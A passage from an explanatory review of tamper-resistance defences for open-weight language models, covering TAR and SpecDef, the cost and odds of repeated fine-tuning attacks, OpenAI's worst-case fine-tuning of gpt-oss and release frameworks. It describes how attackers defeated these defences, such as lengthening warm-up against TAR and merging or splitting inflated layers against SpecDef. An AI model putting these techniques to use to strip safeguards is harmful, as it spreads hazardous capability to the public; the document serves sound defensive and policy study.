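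The proof also assumes that the real attacker uses plain gradient descent, with the same data and learning rate as the simulation. It therefore supports simulating longer attacks, but doesn't cover attacks that differ in anything other than length. The weak result with Toxic-DPO data suggests that those differences matter in practice.

### The price in general ability

Tamirisa and colleagues varied the weight that TAR's training gives to resistance relative to retained ability. They measured general ability before any attack and the biology score after attack, averaged over the test suite.

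| Weight on resistance | General ability | Biology score after attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% |
| 1 | 62.5% | 39.9% |
| 4 | 54.7% | 35.2% |

The first version of the defence lowers the biology score by 30.6 points and ability by 4.8. The heavier weight lowers the biology score by only another 4.7 points, and ability by a further 7.8. TAR's published biology model uses the heavier weight, so it lost a lot of ability for its last few points of resistance.

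Multiple-choice scores may understate how much general ability the defence removes. Qi and colleagues tested TAR's second biology release on GSM8K, which consists of school-level mathematics problems that the model has to work through in writing. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, although school mathematics has nothing to do with hazardous biology. On MMLU, the 8B TAR model trained for the study of weight editing scored 47.4%, against 68.0% for the undefended model.

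The evidence is thin and mixed on whether training on more attacks makes a model less useful. One would expect the loss to grow with each attack, since each places another demand on the same weights. Adding ART to an undefended Gemma model made it refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Adding it to a TAR model reduced such refusals from 13.5% to 5% and brought its answers slightly closer to the reference answers. The PATCHER paper reports that the model remains useful and that people can still fine-tune it for ordinary tasks.

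### Slowing every attack at once

A defender could avoid choosing training attacks altogether by making the model slow to train on anything. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues take this approach, using the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move. Consider a loss with two weights:

L(x, y) = ½(ax² + by²)

Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by (1 − ηa) and y by (1 − ηb). If η is larger than 2/a, x overshoots by more each time and training diverges. If a is 10⁸ and b is 1, the steepness in the x direction forces the learning rate below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and even at that limit y needs about 35 million steps to fall by half.

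Their algorithm, SpecDef, creates steep directions without changing what the model does. It picks a few weight matrices and finds the directions in which each one stretches its input most. It multiplies the stretching in those directions by a large number α, then inserts an extra layer C that cancels the change:

C W′ = W

W is the original matrix and W′ is the inflated one. In exact arithmetic the model's outputs stay the same, and in tests no benchmark score changed by more than a point, even with α at one billion. The procedure took less than 15 seconds for ten layers of gpt-oss-20b. It therefore avoids the heavy computation and the initial loss of ability that come with TAR.

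In the experiments, fine-tuning broke the model within a few steps when α was large enough. With α at 10,000, a Llama model that had unlearned hazardous biology broke down within about 10 steps at all five learning rates tested, from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵. SpecDef also stopped LoRA on gpt-oss-20b, where every run diverged by step 10 at all three learning rates tested. These results are the best evidence in any of these papers that one defence can resist both ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA without simulating either.

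Rosati and colleagues acknowledge, however, that SpecDef currently prevents training on all data, including harmless data, which takes away one of the main reasons for using an open-weight model. They suggest that later versions might block training only on particular kinds of data.

### What the convergence proof covers

The theory has two parts. The first proves that inflating a weight matrix forces up the curvature of the loss, provided that the inflated directions line up well enough with those of neighbouring parts of the network. The second uses standard results about how long training takes. For the fastest general method that uses only gradients, on a smooth bowl-shaped loss, training is sure to come within ε of the minimum once the number of steps reaches

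√(2L‖θ₀ − θ*‖² / ε) − 1

Here L is the maximum curvature, θ₀ the released weights and θ* the weights at the minimum. Multiplying L by 10,000 makes this number about a hundred times larger.

According to the abstract, SpecDef can "provably" slow training, but this formula only gives the point by which training is sure to have succeeded. Training on a particular model may succeed earlier, as it clearly did in some of the experiments. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, LoRA needed 580 steps to reach the attacker's target on the unmodified 20-billion-parameter model. With α at 1,000 it needed 16, although at least one run also damaged the model. A defence that is too weak can therefore help the attacker. Rosati and colleagues explain that steeper slopes give larger gradients, which speed up training as long as the steps don't diverge.

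The α needed also varies with the task. An α of 10,000 was enough to stop the Llama model from relearning biology. But when the attack trained on harmful conversations from BeaverTails at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, it reached its target in about 13 steps at the same α, down from 293, again with damage in at least one run. Only an α of one million stopped that attack in every run at every rate tested. The developer doesn't have to simulate attacks, but still has to guess what the attacker will train on when choosing α.

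The formal analysis doesn't cover Adam either. Rosati and colleagues argue that optimisers like it have no better guarantees than the method they analyse, and they rely on experiments for the rest. They also tested three optimisers that account for curvature, and each diverged once α was high enough.

The theory does not cover some attacks. SpecDef leaves the model's answers unchanged, so a jailbreak prompt that worked before should still work. Distillation needs only those answers, and Rosati and colleagues exclude it from their claims. They also concede that an attacker could restore each original matrix by merging the inflated matrix with the layer that cancels the inflation.

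Hiding the added layers better wouldn't solve the problem, because Rosati and colleagues prove a more general limit. An attacker can spread the inflated stretching over extra layers. If k layers share a factor of α, each has to carry only its k-th root:

α → α^(1/k)

Split across three layers, a factor of one million becomes 100 in each. If the defender squares α, the attacker needs only twice as many layers to keep the factor in each layer the same. Under fairly standard assumptions about the network, the proof covers every defence that works by raising curvature without limit while leaving the model's outputs unchanged.

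In a test on a 360-million-parameter model in which SpecDef had altered every layer, undoing the defence required a model about four times as large when α was 100,000, and ten times as large when α was 10 million. At the higher α, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

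## What it means that attackers have unlimited time

Undoing SpecDef takes extra memory, and undoing TAR takes a longer warm-up and several hundred more steps. These requirements might stop someone who has only one afternoon. But attackers can start whenever they like, fail as often as they like, and use methods invented after the model's release. The developer has to choose a defence before release and can't change it afterwards.

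### A release cannot be recalled

Tamirisa and colleagues concede that released models "cannot be 'unreleased'", so a broken defence cannot be repaired in copies people have already downloaded. In October 2024 they published a second TAR biology model without the first one's weakness to the chat format. A company hosting the model could have moved every user to the new version at once, but anyone who had downloaded the first version still had it. About eight weeks later, Qi and colleagues published attacks that restored most of the second version's biology score.

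Attackers can also get past a hosted model's safeguards, but the host can then respond. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that a fix for an open model works only if the people who built on the model choose to adopt it. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models.

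Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four groups: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers who can run LoRA on one machine, professional teams that can do full fine-tuning, and organisations with resources comparable to the model developer's. A defence that stops the first two groups might still not protect the model for long, because a professional team can remove the safeguard and publish the altered weights for ordinary users to download and run.

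### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table extends the earlier example of an attack that works one time in five.

| Chance that one attempt works | After 5 attempts | After 20 attempts | After 100 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
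| 20% | 67% | 99% | Almost 100% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% | 299 |

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and costs c, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average and should expect to spend c/p. Casper and colleagues suggest that even an attack lasting thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. At $30 an attempt, cutting p from 20% to 1% would raise the expected cost from $150 to $3,000, which would discourage a casual attacker but not a criminal group.

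The same arithmetic makes it hard to show that p is low. If an attack fails in all of n test runs, the testers can be 95% confident only that p is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Each of TAR's corrected scores comes from three runs. If an attack fails in all three runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. With five failed runs, the limit is 45%. Showing that one attack works less than 1% of the time takes about 300 failed runs, and the testers would have to repeat this for every attack they wanted to rule out.

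The formula for repeated tries is wrong when attempts fail for a shared reason. Suppose an attack always works on models with a certain weakness and never works on others, and the attacker thinks there is a 20% chance that the target model has it. Twenty attempts then have the same 20% chance of success as one, because they all have the same result. Running one attack with many random seeds is therefore less useful than the table implies if the seed doesn't determine the outcome.

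Attackers can also do better than the formula predicts, because they learn from their failures. Qi's group noticed TAR's loss spike and lengthened the warm-up, which raised p between attempts and turned an unreliable attack into a consistent one.

An attacker also has to know when an attack has worked. This is easy when the aim is to remove refusal, since the model either complies or doesn't. Someone trying to recover hazardous knowledge may not be able to tell a correct answer from a confident wrong one, and so may not know which of a hundred altered models to keep. A benchmark such as WMDP can help them choose, but its questions test only a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

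Repeated failure is a bigger problem for attackers when others can see it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, estimated that a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b would need 367 tries at each problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. They think so many tries would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but that a well-resourced group working in private might manage them. Fine-tuning a downloaded model is always private, so nobody sees the failed runs.

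### Steps, hours and dollars

A limit of 500 fine-tuning steps can sound like a long siege. But if a high-end processor sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is a fairly modest assumption, the estimate by Qi's group of the arithmetic in a 1,000-step attack on TAR works out at

8.8 × 10¹⁷ / 10¹⁴ = 8,800 seconds

or about two and a half hours. Five hundred steps would take 73 minutes on one processor, or about nine minutes if eight processors shared the work perfectly.

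Longer attacks are still cheap. O'Brien's group attacked their filtered models for 17 hours on two processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Casper and colleagues say that thousands of steps may take only minutes. That looks optimistic for this hardware, on which 1,000 steps would have taken about 1.7 hours, though their cost estimate is closer.

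A limit on steps is also a poor measure of how much work the attacker has done. An attacker can put more examples into each step, and the limit applies only to a single run, so a 40-trial search in TamperBench could use up to 40,960 steps. The limit also excludes the days or months an attacker might spend finding data, reading the paper that describes the defence and working out why the last attempt failed. For a defence like TAR, this preparation may take far longer than the training, and only one attacker has to do it.

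### What a safe's rating promises

The TL-15 rating for safes specifies an attacker, a set of tools and a time of 15 minutes. A claim about a tamper-resistance defence could likewise specify the fine-tuning methods, settings and amount of computation that the defence withstands.

But fifteen minutes of resistance helps the owner of a safe much more than the developer of an open-weight model. The owner can install an alarm and expect somebody to arrive while the burglar is still drilling, but nobody will interrupt an attacker who is fine-tuning a model at home. A burglar who damages the lock may also make the safe harder to open, whereas an attacker who ruins a model can start again from a fresh copy. And opening one safe doesn't open others of the same design, but one person can strip a model's safeguards and share the result with everyone.

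So a bounded claim can be accurate even if the defence provides little security. Resistance to 500 fine-tuning steps is useful if the effort of overcoming it deters attackers, or if something reduces the danger during the delay.

### What delay can buy

Tamper resistance is most clearly useful against accidents. A user who fine-tunes a model once on harmless data, with no wish to remove its safeguards, won't keep trying until an attempt succeeds. Suppose this fine-tuning removed the safeguards from 90% of undefended models and 20% of defended ones. If a thousand people each fine-tuned one model, the defence would reduce the number of unsafe models from 900 to 200. However, the defence would need to leave ordinary fine-tuning intact, and SpecDef does not.

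The computing power and expertise that an attack requires may also deter less able attackers. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much of both to run and fine-tune that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced groups. A defence that raised these requirements would reduce the number of people able to attack such a model themselves.

Only one attacker has to make and publish an unguarded version of a model for others to get it. If a thousand people each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Once a copy is public, deterrence depends on how hard it is to find. Websites that host models could remove such copies, and Tse and colleagues regard these sites as one of the main remaining points of control. But Casper and colleagues report that hosts like Hugging Face struggle to identify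 models that break their rules. Thousands of text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation.

Delaying attackers is also more useful while they cannot get a comparable model without a defence. If a defence holds for t months and an equally capable undefended model appears after m months, the defence is useful for the shorter period. It is most useful for a model well ahead of other open models, because m is then largest.

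There is no good estimate of m, but there are estimates of how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months, using sources from 2024 and 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on release policy, says open models catch up "in only a few months". These estimates suggest that m is probably months rather than years, since developers who can match a closed model that quickly can presumably match an open one too. TAR's second biology model lasted about eight weeks before someone published a successful attack on it. A defence that lasted no longer would cover only about a third of even a six-month gap.

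The lag also gives society some time to prepare. People have usually seen a hosted model do something dangerous months before an open model can, which leaves time for measures such as repairing software or tightening checks on orders for synthetic DNA. Tse and colleagues say the net risk depends on whether such measures spread faster than the capability does. A tamper-resistance defence could add a little to this head start.

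### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

If someone will eventually remove a model's safeguards, a developer can try to find out how dangerous the model would be without them. Wallace's group at OpenAI did this before the company released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The main method was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of giving it example answers to copy.

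Wallace and colleagues easily removed almost all of the model's refusals of unsafe requests by rewarding compliance during training, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory instructions with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges.

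They compared the result with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It couldn't match human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average.

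The training did little to improve the model's hacking. Its scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and it solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which specialised training didn't fix. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area.

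This worst-case estimate is a much better basis for a release decision than a count of refusals, because it doesn't depend on the safeguards staying in place. But it was made with the methods of mid-2025, and attackers can apply later methods to the same model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small, that their tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out.

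METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight as implemented and one more, on publishing clear criteria for the High level, as partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not disclose them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came. METR also notes that the test excluded attackers with larger budgets, such as a biology company that retrains the model extensively and then publishes the new weights. METR's review was limited because it worked under a nondisclosure agreement, considered only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

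Part of OpenAI's case was that gpt-oss added little to the danger from existing open models. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison alone. If a rule allows each new model to be slightly more dangerous than the last, for example by 3 points, ten releases could raise the danger by 30 points without any developer breaking the rule.

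As of 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release.

### What developers and official bodies now ask for

Tse and colleagues want such tests to be required before any frontier open-weight release. They say developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into, and should set stricter limits on dangerous capability than for a hosted model. Their list of changes to test includes fine-tuning, pruning, quantisation, merging and distillation.

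The framework sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the risk is acceptable even for copies that someone has stripped of safeguards or trained to do harm.
- **Yellow:** the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release. If a model enters this zone after release, nobody can recall it, and the response has to come from hosting sites and the rest of society.

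Under the green rule, a model has to be acceptable without its tamper-resistance defence, so the defence does not count. But Tse and colleagues say elsewhere that the remaining risk depends largely on whether safety training survives further training, which would mean that a durable enough safeguard could move a model from yellow to green. They recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, so developers could reasonably disagree about how much a defence should count.

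Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people gained access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights last. Z.AI co-wrote the framework that presents this release as an example, so the example isn't independent evidence that the approach works. But staged release does give outside testers time to study the model while the developer can still keep the weights private. Eight weeks of such testing might have exposed the weakness in TAR's second biology model before anyone could download it, but would not have protected the model against attack methods invented later.

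*Beyond the Binary* also proposes a tiered system, in which the degree of access depends on demonstrated safety and on the risk in context. Casper and colleagues discuss technical ways to give partial access, such as keeping some of a model's layers on the developer's server. These methods are not yet dependable, because attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts of small models, and it is unclear how much harder this is for large ones.

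Official guidance mostly covers the duties of developers and the businesses that build on their models. According to Tse and colleagues, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest open models to run adversarial tests and report serious incidents. Someone who significantly alters a model's capabilities or risks can become responsible for it as a provider. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls for shared rules, warnings to users and clear lists of prohibited uses. An attacker working in private is unlikely to follow any of this guidance, so the rules do more to prevent careless releases than deliberate tampering.

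Qi and colleagues note that 2024 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had begun to suggest durable safeguards as a way to manage the risks of open models. They worry that flawed tests could mislead policymakers into relying on defences that don't work.

The need for such defences may grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a safeguarded model and a stripped copy widens with model size. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace. OpenAI could release gpt-oss because it judged the model acceptable without its safeguards. A developer whose model failed that test would have to keep the weights private or find a defence that lasts. Wallace and colleagues list tamper-resistance training among the methods that may need further development.
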